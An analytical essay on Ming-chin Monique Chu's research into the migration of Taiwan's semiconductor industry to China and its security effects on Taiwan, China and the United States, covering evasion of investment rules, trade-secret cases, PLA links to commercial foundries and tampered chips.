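# Ming-chin Monique Chu on the security externalities of cross-Strait semiconductor integration

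## Chu's question and the idea of a security externality

Taiwan is home to the world's leading contract chip manufacturers. China claims the island as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Taiwanese chip companies have nevertheless sent capital, technology and people to mainland China for more than two decades. Ming-chin Monique Chu, a political scientist at the University of Southampton, calls this movement sectoral migration and asks how it has affected the security of Taiwan, China and the United States. The companies moved for profit, but the three governments have to deal with any military consequences.

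Chu began studying the subject as a doctoral student at Cambridge. She published preliminary findings in an article, *Controlling the Uncontrollable* (2008), and turned the thesis into a book, *The East Asian Computer Chip War* (2013). For the book, she held over 160 rounds of interviews with people close to the decisions, such as policymakers and industry executives. She combined the results with secondary data, as she explains in *Impact of globalization on security*, a short summary she wrote at Oxford. Chu and Scott Kastner, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, edited *Globalization and Security Relations across the Taiwan Strait* (2014), for which Chu wrote the chapter on semiconductors. Her article *China's defence semiconductor industrial base in an age of globalisation* (2024, online since February 2023) examines the flow of resources from Taiwan to Chinese organisations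 with links to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

Interviews are a good way to study a business that was partly illegal. The 2008 article covers how firms violated Taiwan's rules on investment in China, and nobody publishes statistics on those violations. Interviews are weaker evidence on other points. If an official tells an interviewer that the migration endangers Taiwan, that is good evidence that officials are worried, but much poorer evidence that Chinese missiles now work better.

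### Why a chip plant matters to an army

Making a chip takes three main stages. Engineers design the circuit. A fabrication plant, or fab, builds the circuit layer by layer on a silicon wafer. A packaging plant then cuts up the wafer, encases each chip, adds electrical contacts and tests it. Different companies in different countries can carry out each stage, and the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, in *Mapping China's semiconductor ecosystem in global context*, credits this division of labour with much of the industry's efficiency and innovation. A foundry is a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs, so what it makes depends on its customers.

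Chips are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. A phone and a guided missile use similar circuits to receive and process satellite positioning signals, though a missile's chips may also have to survive heat, shock or radiation that would ruin a phone's. Older chips have military uses too, so a plant in China can still pose a security risk even if its technology is old. In *China's Strides in Weaponising the Legacy Chips Supply Chain*, Chin (2025) describes how older generations of chip, typically those that manufacturers class at 28 nanometres and above, go into cars, industrial equipment, energy systems and defence electronics. An article in the Council on Geostrategy's online magazine likewise says that weapons "do not rely on the most advanced foundries".

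### An effect that nobody in the deal pays for

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that a transaction brings to someone outside it. A security externality is a harmful or beneficial effect that a commercial transaction has on the security of states, and that the firms involved do not count in their own costs or gains.

The idea of a security externality comes from a dispute about why free trade is rare. Many scholars had explained this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two countries would both gain from opening their markets, but each is tempted to stay closed while the other opens, so both stay closed. Gowa (1989), in *Bipolarity, Multipolarity, and Free Trade*, objected that this account leaves out how trade affects power. Trade lets a country use its resources more efficiently, and the country can spend some of the gains on arms, which help its trading partner if the two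 are allies and threaten it if they are adversaries. Gowa and Mansfield (1993), in *Power Politics and International Trade*, concluded that free trade is more likely within military alliances than across them. Gowa had also argued that markets open more easily in a world of two great powers than of several, partly because allies in a two-power world can less credibly threaten to leave.

In theory, allies should trade more with one another, but the earlier statistical studies that Long (2003) reviewed in *Defense Pacts and International Trade* had inconsistent findings.

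In her abstracts and summaries, Chu writes of security "implications", "ramifications" and "repercussions", while the term "externality" belongs to Gowa's literature. The term still fits her subject. In the 2008 article she contends that "profit-driven activities have triggered multi-layered strategic challenges" for Taiwan and the United States, which is close to a definition of a security externality. Her mechanism is more specific than Gowa's, which works through national income and would apply to shoes as well as to semiconductors. Chu is concerned with a product that goes into the weapons themselves.

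Her case also fits the theory poorly. Syaru Shirley Lin observes in *Taiwan's China Dilemma* that Taiwan's most important economic partner is also a threat to its existence. Gowa and Mansfield's reasoning would predict little trade between such a pair if governments decided everything. But firms choose where to build, so a government that fears the consequences has to stop them.

Suppose, to take an invented example, that a Taiwanese firm gains 100 from building a plant in China. The plant strengthens China's armed forces, which adds 30 to Taiwan's security costs and 100 to those of the United States. The firm builds the plant because it considers only its own gain, but the firm, Taiwan and the United States are together 30 worse off, since 100 − 30 − 100 = −30.

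Suppose now that the plant also makes war less likely, because both sides have more to lose. Let a war cost Taiwan 6,000 and the United States 4,000, and let the plant cut the chance of one by 1.5 percentage points. That cut is worth 90 to Taiwan and 60 to the United States, and the signs change:

| Invented case | Firm | Taiwan | United States | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plant only adds security costs | +100 | −30 | −100 | −30 |
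| The plant also makes war less likely | +100 | +60 | −40 | +120 |

The externality itself, which leaves out the firm's profit, goes from −130 to +20. It is still harmful to the United States.

With these figures, a cut of 0.3 percentage points in the chance of war brings the three-way total up to zero, and a cut of 1.3 points cancels the security costs. Nobody can measure the probability of a war over Taiwan that precisely, so two careful analysts could disagree about whether the same plant does harm or good.

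The first row of the table also holds a problem that is easy to miss. A government in Taipei that weighed the firm's profit against Taiwan's own security costs would find a gain of 70 and approve the plant. The larger cost falls on Washington, which has no seat at that table. (China is absent from the sums too. It presumably gains from the plant, and an analyst who counted every country's welfare equally would have to add that in.)

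*International Trade and Transnational Insecurity* uses a formal model to show that the harmful case is logically possible. In the model, countries trade while arming themselves for disputes over land, oil or water. At some world prices, free trade strengthens the motive to arm so much that the extra security costs exceed the gains from trade. The model does not include chips and cannot establish which case Taiwan is in.

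### Three things it is easily confused with

When a plant moves to China and engineers in Taiwan lose their jobs, Taiwan suffers an economic loss, which may well fall on people who had no say in the move. The loss becomes a security externality only if it leaves Taiwan easier to attack or pressure, for example because Taiwan can no longer afford its defences or has lost skills that its arms makers need.

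Economic coercion differs from a security externality in its intent. If Beijing threatened to close Taiwanese-owned plants unless Taipei changed a policy, it would be deliberately threatening harm to pressure Taipei, which was not the purpose of the firm that built the plants.

Weaponised interdependence is a more recent idea and is closer to Chu's subject. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it as a condition under which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. Farrell and Newman (2019) set out the theory in *Weaponized Interdependence*, starting from the tendency of large networks to develop hubs, a few points through which most of the traffic passes. A state with legal authority over a hub can gather information from what flows through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut an adversary off (the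 "chokepoint effect").

A state also needs the right institutions at home. In financial messaging, the system through which banks arrange transfers, Farrell and Newman expect the United States and its allies to be able both to watch others and to cut them off. On the internet, they expect the United States to be able only to watch, because it lacks the domestic institutions to order a cutoff. They mention supply chains only in passing, as an area where "anecdotal evidence" points to something similar.

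So weaponised interdependence requires a hub and a government able to use it, while a security externality can arise without either, for example when one modest plant trains engineers for a weapons maker. But the two can be connected. Each customer that moves its orders to the same cheap and reliable foundry makes a sensible choice, but ignores its small contribution to everybody's dependence on that foundry. Enough of these choices make the foundry a hub, which some government may then use.

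### How wide should security be?

Traditional security studies deals with military force and states. Chu takes what she calls a widener's approach, in which security covers economic and technological matters as well as defence, and actors other than states can create threats. She ends the 2008 article by calling for the field to adopt this approach. The inclusion of non-state actors matters most for her subject, because a scholar who watched only governments would see Taipei restricting investment in China and might conclude that the problem was under control, while firms were finding ways round the restrictions.

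In her Oxford summary Chu argues that the migration has significantly helped China's "chronically weak" microelectronics sector, and she then lists four security repercussions:

1. economic insecurity;
2. concern over China's growing chip capability, what it contributes to military modernisation, and the resulting shift in the balance of power towards Beijing;
3. technological insecurity, both from a narrowing technology gap and from the prospect of information warfare through tampered chips, which she calls chipping;
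4. fear that a state which depends on foreign suppliers could lose access to critical chips.

All four effects on the list are harms. If a plant made war less likely, that would be a security effect by any definition, but the list would not include it.

Two older schools of thought would each predict something simpler. Realists see states as rivals with no higher authority above them, so they ask which side gains more power from an exchange. China gets factories and skills that it lacked, so a realist would expect the balance of power to move against Taiwan and the United States, and would want the migration stopped. Liberals look at what both sides would lose by fighting. Farrell and Newman summarise the views of two leading liberals, Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who argue that global networks tend to make states depend on one another, which blunts coercion. Nye adds that entangled states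 are less likely to launch attacks that would hurt themselves. On that view, a Taiwanese plant in China makes war slightly less likely.

In her chapter in the volume with Kastner, Chu departs from the realist account. She argues that production across the Strait has created vulnerabilities for the key players in a more complex way than the Pentagon's "unexamined Realist claims" suggested. She still accepts part of the realist premise. In her evidence to the House of Lords International Relations Committee, in *UK Foreign Policy in Changed World Conditions* (2018), she says that when a state's capabilities grow, its leaders tend to define its interests more expansively. If that is right, a stronger Chinese chip industry may affect what Beijing wants as well as what it can do. She seems to disagree with the Pentagon about how much a single balance of power can capture, since a country can gain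 capability from the migration and still depend on foreigners for the chips it needs most.

A wide notion of security can make any trade look like a threat, since wheat feeds soldiers and a closed shoe factory hurts the economy. If such effects count, the word "security" no longer separates dangerous deals from merely unwelcome ones, and any industry that dislikes foreign competition can invoke it. Gowa's narrower theory has a similar problem, because if the gains from trade can pay for arms, all profitable trade with an adversary does some harm.

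One answer is that chips are special. Lin (2023), in *Balancing global industries and national defence*, gives three reasons for calling the industry strategic: it earns high returns and benefits the wider economy, other industries cannot do without its products, and weapons contain chips. As a security argument, only the third would persuade a traditionalist. The first would apply to any sufficiently profitable industry, and Lin labels the second only a "quasi-security" rationale.

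A better answer is to hold each claim to a stricter test. Anyone who calls a deal a security problem should be able to show how it changed some state's ability to deter an attack, fight a war or resist pressure, compared with what would have happened without it. If a Chinese company could have bought the same know-how from another country a year later, the Taiwanese deal saved the PLA one year. Economic insecurity, the first item on Chu's list, is the hardest to justify under this test, because lost income and jobs affect security only indirectly. Military modernisation and the loss of critical supplies meet the test much more easily. Technological insecurity meets it in some cases. A tampered chip in a weapon clearly qualifies, but a narrower gap in consumer electronics counts only to the extent that the armed forces can use the technology.

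Dual use alone is not enough to establish a security externality. Weapons can run on the same older chips as cars, so almost any fab in China could in principle supply the PLA, and an argument based on what a plant could make would apply to the whole industry. A stronger case needs a record of which Chinese organisations received the money, technology and engineers, and what they then supplied to the armed forces.

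## How Taiwan's chip industry moved to China

Chu's whole argument rests on the premise that the migration did a great deal to build up China's weak chip industry.

China's chip industry was weak. It started in the 1950s with Soviet support, and in the 1990s the state funded new fabs through its Project 908 programme, according to the Economics Observatory's *What's happening in China's semiconductor industry*. In 1995 the best Chinese plants were still about five years behind Taiwan's and nine behind the world's leaders. By the end of the decade Chinese firms supplied only around 15% of their home market. In *Challenges to Foreign Investment in High-Tech Semiconductor Production in China*, a study in the US International Trade Commission's journal, Yinug (2009) blames this largely on the ministries that ran the companies.

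The best evidence for Chu's premise is that the only Chinese chipmaker to come near the frontier was founded and partly staffed by people from Taiwan. Richard Chang, who had run a Taiwanese chipmaker, founded Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) in Shanghai in 2000. By 2002 SMIC was making chips at 180 nanometres (a smaller number means a newer process), about one generation behind Taiwan's two big foundries, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC). Around 530 of its roughly 3,000 employees came from Taiwan. By mid-2008 SMIC had reached 65 nanometres, again one generation behind the best, while every other major Chinese-owned firm was using processes that had been leading edge 10 to 15 years earlier, as Yinug found.

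### Why they went

Beijing had been courting chipmakers for years by the time China became the world's largest national market for chips in 2005. Circular 18, a policy document from June 2000, exempted chipmakers from corporate income tax for five years from their first profitable year and halved the rate for the next five. It also exempted imported machinery from duty and value-added tax. Cities offered their own incentives, and Suzhou reportedly promised UMC free use of a site and half-rate corporate tax for ten years. Chinese planners had modelled much of this on the incentives Taiwan used to build its own industry.

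The Chinese market is a weaker reason to build a fab in China than it seems, because a company could make chips in Taiwan and export them. Chips are small and cheap to ship, and China dropped its last tariffs on them in 2005. Cheap labour matters more in packaging than in fabrication, where most of the money goes on machines. In 2008 China had some 200 packaging and testing plants but only about 30 fabs. TSMC's motives were to compete with subsidised Chinese rivals and to supply foreign customers who wanted chips made in China so that their products would meet Chinese local-content rules.

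China also drew talent from Taiwan. Half of SMIC's early workforce had a year's experience or less, so the company needed people who had already run a fab. It attracted them with stock options, quick promotion and a housing estate with a bilingual school. Chang (2010), in *Transnational production of Taiwanese integrated circuit industry in China*, describes the resulting conflict between firms, which thought they had to expand to the mainland to stay competitive, and the government, which feared harm to domestic industry and dependence on China.

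### The ban and its conditional lifting

From 1996 Taiwan reviewed high-technology investments in China case by case, capped each at $50 million, and banned chip fabs. In March 2002, after heavy lobbying by TSMC and UMC, the government agreed to allow fabs under conditions designed to keep the newest technology in Taiwan. A company could build fabs in China only for wafers of 200 millimetres or smaller, using second-hand machines and processes of 250 nanometres or older. It first had to run a more modern 300-millimetre fab in Taiwan at full production for six months. The government would permit three fabs in China by 2005.

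These rules held back the companies that obeyed them. By April 2008, only one Taiwanese-owned fab was operating in China, TSMC's plant in Shanghai. SMIC was not legally a Taiwanese company, so it could use any process it could get, which gave it an edge over TSMC on the mainland. The restrictions may therefore have shifted some of the migration from Taiwanese companies to start-ups run by their former staff. That is arguably worse for Taiwan, because a Taiwanese company that owns its Chinese plant has good reason to guard its secrets there.

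The ways round Taiwan's rules, which Chu examines in the 2008 article, differ by channel, as do a government's chances of noticing.

### Money

Taiwanese investments in China were normally on record, because listed companies had to disclose their holdings to shareholders and large projects needed official approval. Firms usually got around this by investing through a company in a third jurisdiction. SMIC was registered in the Cayman Islands, as was Grace Semiconductor, a Shanghai start-up founded by a Taiwanese tycoon's son and a son of Jiang Zemin, then China's leader. A SMIC representative conceded that the company did not necessarily know who its ultimate investors were. Taiwanese officials resorted to asking firms to sign declarations that they had not invested, and several firms admitted that they had.

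Stopping all Taiwanese investment would probably have achieved little, because SMIC could raise money elsewhere. Chinese banks put $480 million into the company, and American investors reportedly held half its equity.

### Machines, recipes and designs

Chipmaking machines are the easiest part of the technology to control because they are large, expensive and available from few suppliers, but their owners can resell them. In January 2002 UMC decided to sell 200-millimetre equipment from one of its Taiwanese fabs to a broker in the British Virgin Islands. Industry observers had never heard of the broker, and some suspected that the machines were bound for China. Controls also depend on cooperation from other suppliers. When the US government refused a licence for equipment that SMIC wanted in 2001, SMIC bought the same type in Europe.

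A process recipe is much harder to catch because it fits in an email. It lists the settings, such as temperatures, gases and timings, for the hundreds of steps that turn a blank wafer into chips. TSMC sued SMIC in December 2003 and later produced a message in which a SMIC official asked a TSMC employee for process information and apologised for the length of the list. TSMC also took SMIC's chips apart and argued that their structure showed copying. The Jamestown Foundation's *Star Hostage*, an article published in early 2025, describes TSMC's lawsuits over patents and trade secrets as successful. However, an owner can examine a copied chip only after the copier has a working production line.

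A chip designed in Taiwan for a Chinese company may not need to cross the Strait until it is finished. Simov and Swanström (2025), in *Safeguarding the Global Chip Supply*, describe how the Chinese company Bitmain used a spin-off to buy design work from WiseCore, a Taiwanese firm. WiseCore designed AI chips in Taiwan, had TSMC manufacture them and shipped them to China. The authorities closed the operation in 2022 because the spin-off was active in Taiwan without permission. The arrangement would have been legal if WiseCore had filled orders for a client with no presence in Taiwan.

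Taiwan did not treat building cleanrooms, the dust-free halls in which fabs operate, as a core technology, so L&K Engineering, a Taiwanese cleanroom specialist, could expand to China. It became a key supplier to SMIC.

### People

Engineers bring experience that nobody has fully written down. Most of the chips from a new production line may be defective, and engineers have to work out which of several hundred steps is at fault. They need that experience to raise the yield, which is the share of chips that work.

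Taiwan restricted engineers from moving to Chinese chip firms. Such restrictions are hard to enforce because a government cannot easily tell what an engineer does after flying to Shanghai, and a democracy that forbids people to change jobs will meet resistance. SMIC considered suing over the restrictions, on the grounds that Taiwanese engineers were free to work for foreign companies in Singapore or the United States and that SMIC was a foreign company too. TSMC acknowledged losing more than 100 engineers to SMIC but disputed press reports of 400.

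### UMC and He Jian

The best-known prosecution involved He Jian Technology and concerned all three channels. He Jian, a Suzhou start-up registered in the British Virgin Islands, set up its fab in 2002. Its president had been deputy director of a UMC fab until March of that year. UMC admitted that many of He Jian's managers had worked for UMC but denied investing in the company.

Prosecutors in Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, opened an investigation in February 2005. On 9 January 2006 they indicted UMC's chairman, Robert Tsao, and vice-chairman, John Hsuan, who both resigned the same day. The Taipei Times (2006) reported that the prosecutors had lists of orders UMC had offered to He Jian and evidence that UMC had transferred core technology. TIME described the alleged transfer as one of "technology, funds and personnel". UMC (2006) said the indictment was political.

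Prosecutors accused the two men of breach of trust, for hiding the investment from UMC's shareholders, and of breaking the accounting law, for leaving it out of the company's reports. Neither charge was about China. The economics ministry did impose a fine under the investment rules, but it was NT$5 million, about $152,500, when press reports put the cost of the Suzhou plant at $1 billion. A Taipei court overturned the fine on 19 July 2007. It held that UMC had given He Jian only technical assistance, which was not an investment, according to the Taipei Times (2007). The ministry appealed, and in August prosecutors asked for two years in prison for Tsao and 22 months for Hsuan.

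Shen reported in *Former UMC execs found not guilty in Hejian case retrial* that the High Court acquitted both former UMC executives, the Supreme Court ordered a retrial, and the High Court acquitted them again in 2010. The court apparently did so because prosecutors had not shown any financial loss to UMC, according to *UMC bosses not guilt of illegal investment*, a brief item on the technology news site Fudzilla.

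On that reasoning, a security externality comes close to being a legal defence. The law on breach of trust protects shareholders, so the more UMC gained from He Jian, the weaker the case against its managers, even if Taiwan had become less safe. The court overturned the fine on other grounds, because the ministry had imposed it for an investment and the court found that UMC had provided only know-how.

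### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

UMC was in court again a decade later, this time over American technology. It had agreed to develop memory chips with Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company. Engineers left the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, the largest American memory-chip maker, for UMC and took Micron's files with them. *Micron versus UMC and Fujian Jinhua* (Erie 2025) uses the dispute to examine China's broader effort to strengthen its chip industry through investment abroad.

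A US grand jury indicted UMC, Jinhua and three individuals in 2018. UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft, accepted a $60 million fine and agreed to help prosecute Jinhua, according to the Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*. A court in Taichung, Taiwan, found UMC and three employees guilty in 2020 and fined the company NT$100 million, Focus Taiwan reported. UMC then settled with Micron, and an appeal court cut the fine to NT$20 million and gave two of the employees probation, according to TIPLO's *UMC handed TWD20 million for trade secrets theft lawsuit launched by Micron*.

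In 2024 a US judge acquitted the Chinese company, Jinhua, because prosecutors had not proved that it misappropriated Micron's data, the South China Morning Post reported. The courts thus established that secrets had reached a company in Taiwan, but not the point that matters for Chu's premise, that Jinhua had stolen them.

### Poaching since 2020

Chinese firms can now hire some TSMC-trained workers without persuading them to emigrate, because TSMC trains staff at its plants in China. Its Nanjing plant has made 16-nanometre chips since 2018. The Jamestown Foundation used profiles on MaiMai, a Chinese counterpart to LinkedIn, to compile a database of people who had moved. It found dozens of former TSMC specialists in technical jobs at Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip-design company, including experts in etching and in raising yields. Others had gone to the memory-chip makers CXMT and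 YMTC and to the toolmaker AMEC.

The database shows that people have moved from TSMC to Huawei, but not how many. The article describes its search as limited and gives no total. It also doesn't show how many of Huawei's engineers came from Samsung's or Intel's Chinese plants, so readers cannot tell whether TSMC matters more. Many of the people on the list may be mainland Chinese who never worked in Taiwan, in which case no border control in Taipei would have affected them. The article also suggests that former Huawei recruiters now at TSMC China are "possibly orchestrating a pipeline", but it offers little evidence beyond their career histories.

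Chinese chip companies now recruit covertly in Taiwan. Simov and Swanström report that investigators have recorded more than 100 cases of attempted poaching since 2020. In March 2025, investigators sent 180 agents to raid 11 companies. One target was SMIC, which had allegedly set up a front company in Hsinchu, TSMC's home city, that posed as a Samoan technology firm. Other Chinese companies ran payrolls through Hong Kong, or had engineers insure themselves through a relative so that no employer would appear in the records. Recruiters favour hiring a senior manager who then brings a trusted team, because this gives them a working group and not just one engineer's knowledge.

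These are mostly allegations. Taiwanese authorities often struggle to find enough evidence to convict, and attempts to poach engineers may fail. Engineers also have reason to refuse, because Taiwanese employers may regard those who return from China as traitors.

### Would China have got there anyway?

Foreign-owned fabs in China produced about $1.2 billion of chips in 2008, roughly 0.5% of the world total of $227 billion. Most of the recent growth came from a Wuxi plant owned by Hynix of South Korea and the European firm STMicroelectronics, which used newer technology than TSMC's plant in Shanghai. These figures, which Yinug took from an industry survey, suggest that Taiwanese companies had hardly moved to China.

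But the survey classified plants by ownership, so it counted SMIC as Chinese. SMIC made a third of China's $4.1 billion output, more than all the foreign-owned fabs combined. The survey did not list He Jian among the foreign firms either. Figures on foreign ownership are nearly useless for measuring a migration that happened largely through offshore companies and people changing jobs.

The harder objection is that Taiwan was replaceable. SMIC licensed processes from Toshiba in Japan and Chartered Semiconductor in Singapore, and later signed a licence with IBM. Its machines came from Europe, Japan and the United States. Chang and other senior managers had worked for Texas Instruments, so some of the expertise considered Taiwanese came from an American company. If Taipei had kept every engineer at home, SMIC could have tried to recruit Koreans, Japanese or Chinese-Americans.

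Perhaps it would have found them, but two facts suggest they would not have been a full substitute. Shanghai's Hua Hong had a Japanese partner, NEC, from the late 1990s, yet it was presumably among the Chinese firms that Yinug found a decade or more behind in 2008. SMIC seems to have wanted TSMC's recipes even though it could license processes elsewhere, which would be odd if the licences were enough. Neither fact is decisive, since SMIC also had more capital than most of its Chinese rivals and may have copied TSMC because copying was cheap.

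Memory chips may support Chu's argument more strongly, because a leak of technology through Taiwan is worth more when nobody will sell that technology to China. According to the US Department of Justice, the indictment of UMC and Jinhua refers to barriers that manufacturers outside China had placed on access to the technology.

Better evidence would come from inside the fabs. Suppose two Chinese plants bought the same machines and the same licence, but only one hired a Taiwanese team. If that plant's yields rose a year sooner, the year would be a fair estimate of what the team contributed. Employment records could show who was running each line when yields improved, and licence contracts could show which steps a Japanese or American firm had already supplied. Records of refused deals would show whether the alternatives were ever available.

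Without such records, the evidence for Chu's premise comes mainly from SMIC. SMIC's example is good evidence that Taiwanese engineers got China to near-modern chipmaking sooner, probably by some years, but much weaker evidence that China could not have reached it without them.

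## How commercial chip-making can strengthen China's military

Improvements at SMIC, a commercial foundry, do not automatically strengthen the PLA, but Chu connects the two in her 2024 article. She argues that the PLA draws on commercial chip firms, that resources from Taiwan reached Chinese firms with links to the PLA, and that those resources increased what the firms could supply. In her account, this made the PLA more capable, including of attacks through tampered chips, and changed relations between Beijing, Taipei and Washington.

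Company filings and research papers can document a link between a chip firm and the armed forces. It is harder to prove that the firm's chips are used in a particular weapon, because militaries don't publish parts lists for their missiles.

### Why the PLA buys from civilian firms

China's leaders built their first chip industry largely for defence. In the Mao era, centrally planned state institutes and factories supplied components for radar, missiles and military communications, according to *From Military Dominance to Military-Civil Fusion*, a study by the Stockholm think tank ISDP. Researchers, factories and military users answered to separate hierarchies and coordinated poorly.

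The Xi'an Institute of Microelectronics Technology, known as the 771 Institute, survives from that system. It grew out of a 1965 project to build a guidance computer for long-range missiles. Lee and Boyle (2020), in *Chinese Nuclear Missile Guidance Systems*, call it perhaps the most important supplier of the chips that steer the PLA's intercontinental missiles. It has about 5,000 employees and runs two foundries.

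In the 1980s China cut defence production, and many military factories turned to civilian goods. The 771 Institute spun off ZTE, now a large telecoms equipment maker. Civilian demand for chips overtook military demand. From the mid-1990s the PLA wanted more advanced chips for its new weapons and often bought them from civilian suppliers, because civilian firms by then led the industry's technical progress.

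China also changed its rules on defence work. Chu cites the defence-industry commission's 2005 regulations on permits for weapons research and production, and its 2007 guide for non-state firms that wanted defence work. By 2008, Chu counted institutional reforms on the mainland among the factors that made the migration more worrying for Taiwan and the United States.

Cost probably explains much of the change. DigiChina's *How Military-Civil Fusion Steps Up China's Semiconductor Industry* (2022) puts the projected peak of the PLA's annual chip spending at $853 million, less than 0.3% of the more than $300 billion that China spends on imported chips each year. He Jian's fab in Suzhou alone reportedly cost more than that peak. A fab also needs steady orders, because engineers raise yields through practice, and makers of phones and appliances provide those orders. Even without any government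 policy, an army that shares their production line gets a process it could not afford to develop alone.

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing on civilian firms and research for defence. ISDP describes a more centralised system under Xi Jinping, in which party, military and government bodies steer civilian capabilities towards defence, with a "national team" of largely civilian firms. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Weapons Technology and Export Controls* (2023) credits the policy with rapid progress in military AI by building on commercial advances. The policy also weakens the common argument that a commercial plant is safe because its owner has no interest in weapons, since the owner's interests matter less if the state can insist on military work.

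Foreign firms in China face some of this pressure. The Jamestown Foundation's *Contract Manufacturing and Technology Transfer Risks* describes Taiwanese manufacturers with growing links to Communist Party organisations, though having such links is very different from being under military orders.

Sometimes the military helps the chip firm. Jingjia Micro, a designer of graphics processors in Changsha, began with military work, used state support to develop chips for radars and satellites, and entered the civilian market only in 2019. Cambricon, which designs AI chips, earned most of its revenue from government and state-owned clients, according to its 2019 prospectus. DigiChina uses the term "step-up" for this pattern, in which defence and government contracts sustain a weak firm until it can compete. The PLA is still buying from companies, as Chu's argument requires, but firms like Jingjia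 received military money before they succeeded commercially.

### What came from Taiwan, and to whom

A PLA-linked firm is a Chinese company or institute with documented ties to the armed forces or the defence industry. Some ties are direct. A PLA research institute owns the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which designs processors for supercomputers, although Jiangnan claims to be civilian. Other firms merely have customers who supply the military, so a looser standard counts more firms as PLA-linked. In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) urged the Pentagon to add firms in fields such as chips, batteries and consumer smart devices to its list of Chinese military companies.

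Chu's references suggest where she looked for such ties. They include the 771 Institute's product guide, an interview with the president of a Shenzhen electronics company about its route into military work, and a notice from Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics that its "Shenwei I" had won a national defence technology award. These are good sources for a military tie, since the companies were advertising it. But a defence award does not establish that anything came from Taiwan. Li's *From FPGA to AI* (2025) reports that Washington has since put Fudan Microelectronics on the Entity List, the US export blacklist.

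The Taiwanese contribution is clearest at SMIC, which hired hundreds of Taiwanese engineers and used TSMC's trade secrets. SMIC's tie to the military is less direct. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology "regularly use the SMIC process to manufacture their test chips", according to an analysis of their papers that DigiChina quotes. Chinese research on radiation-hardened chips, which can survive in space, has relied heavily on SMIC's process design kit, the set of files designers use to see what a fab can make.

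SMIC denies producing for the military. The university's papers do not quite contradict this, because a test chip is not a weapon, and a foundry may receive a design through an intermediary without learning its final use. Brite Semiconductor, a Chinese chip-design company, could be such an intermediary. The Taipei Times, citing a Reuters investigation, reported that Brite's customers include ComNav Technology, which makes satellite navigation systems for China's navy, and that about 85% of Brite's payments to suppliers in 2022 went to SMIC. SMIC is also Brite's second-largest shareholder. Sawt Beirut International, which republished Reuters' findings, reported that at least six of Brite's customers were military suppliers.

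Even so, ComNav may have put its Brite-designed chips into civilian receivers. The evidence supports the claim that military designers can use SMIC's process, directly through a defence university and probably indirectly through Brite. It remains unclear whether SMIC knowingly makes chips for weapons.

Staff have also continued to move between TSMC's mainland plants and Chinese firms. The Jamestown Foundation found that some of these firms are under US sanctions, in some cases for providing technology to the PLA.

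Taiwanese technology can also reach the PLA without any migration. Phytium, a Chinese processor designer with close ties to the PLA, had its chips made by TSMC in Taiwan, according to a Washington Post report that the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy summarised. Si-fu Ou, a fellow at a Taiwanese defence think tank, told the newspaper that "private companies do business and don't consider factors like national security", which is roughly what defines a security externality. Because the chips were made in Taiwan, Phytium could still have bought them if Taipei had stopped all engineers and investment from crossing the Strait.

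### From SMIC's fab to a military drone

The graphics processors in Chinese military aircraft come closest to a complete example. SMIC, with its Taiwanese engineers, had reached 65 nanometres by mid-2008. Jingjia later designed a graphics processor called the JM5400. Chinese military drones and aircraft had previously relied partly on the M9, a 2002 chip from ATI, a Canadian company now owned by the American chipmaker AMD. According to DigiChina, SMIC and Jingjia together gave China the ability to design and make such processors at home. Taiwanese know-how would thus have reached the aircraft through SMIC's process and Jingjia's chip.

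The dates do not fit this story well. According to DigiChina, Jingjia matched the M9's performance only in 2018. By 2008, SMIC already had a process newer than any ATI could have used in 2002. China therefore seems to have spent a decade with a fab that could make such a chip but no company with a suitable design. Even if Taiwanese engineers sped up SMIC's progress by three years, the aircraft may not have received their new processor any sooner.

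This was apparently a weakness in graphics, not in Chinese chip design as a whole. After the United States blocked exports of Intel's Xeon Phi processors in 2015, China replaced them with a processor from the Jiangnan Institute, and the supercomputer that used it became the world's fastest the following year. Weapons scientists use supercomputers to model nuclear detonations and hypersonic missiles. Jingjia's engineers may also have learned faster because they could try out designs at a local foundry, in which case SMIC's early start did matter. Jingjia's production records would help settle this.

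PLA aircraft already had a working graphics chip. Replacing it with a Chinese processor of equal performance would free the PLA from a supplier under a rival's control, but it would not help the aircraft fly or fight better. This independence still passes a strict test for a security effect, because a state can better resist pressure when its suppliers cannot cut it off.

Old chips like the M9 are common in weapons, which take many years to develop and then stay in service for a long time. They are also common elsewhere. According to *A siege broken* (2024), by the Polish think tank OSW, chips of 28 nanometres and above make up more than 70% of the world's processors. The PLA could therefore buy much of what it needs from many sources, and Taiwan can hardly have given it access to chips it would otherwise have lacked. But Chu can still argue that the migration helped China make these chips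 at home. For example, military vehicles use 28- and 40-nanometre chips, and SMIC can produce both.

Chu's material is also old. Most of her Chinese-language sources date from 1991 to 2009, apart from a few later items such as brokers' reports on the defence industry. The older ones include a 1992 journal article on setting up a military foundry and a 2005 article on a radio circuit for satellite-positioning receivers. These sources are valuable evidence of what Chinese defence engineers wanted and how the military market opened to outsiders, but they are of little use for judging what SMIC's newest production lines do for the PLA today. The work by Reuters and DigiChina is more recent and supports Chu on the PLA's links to commercial firms, but it covers Taiwan less.

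### Tampered chips

A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip. It might make the chip fail, weaken its encryption or leak information, and it may do nothing until a particular condition arises.

Outsourcing increases the worry about interference because more people handle the chip. A company without a fab has to send the full layout to a foundry, and more people then package and test the chip. Many designers also buy ready-made blocks of circuitry from outside suppliers. An outsider has far fewer opportunities to interfere when one institute designs, makes and tests the chip itself.

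Trojans are hard to find because engineers can test whether a chip does what it should, but not everything else it might do. Even a modest processor has far more possible internal states than anyone could check, so a dormant Trojan can pass every ordinary test. Engineers can inspect a chip by taking it apart layer by layer, but this destroys the chip and does not prove that the next one is clean. They also need a chip known to be genuine for comparison, which the buyer may not have.

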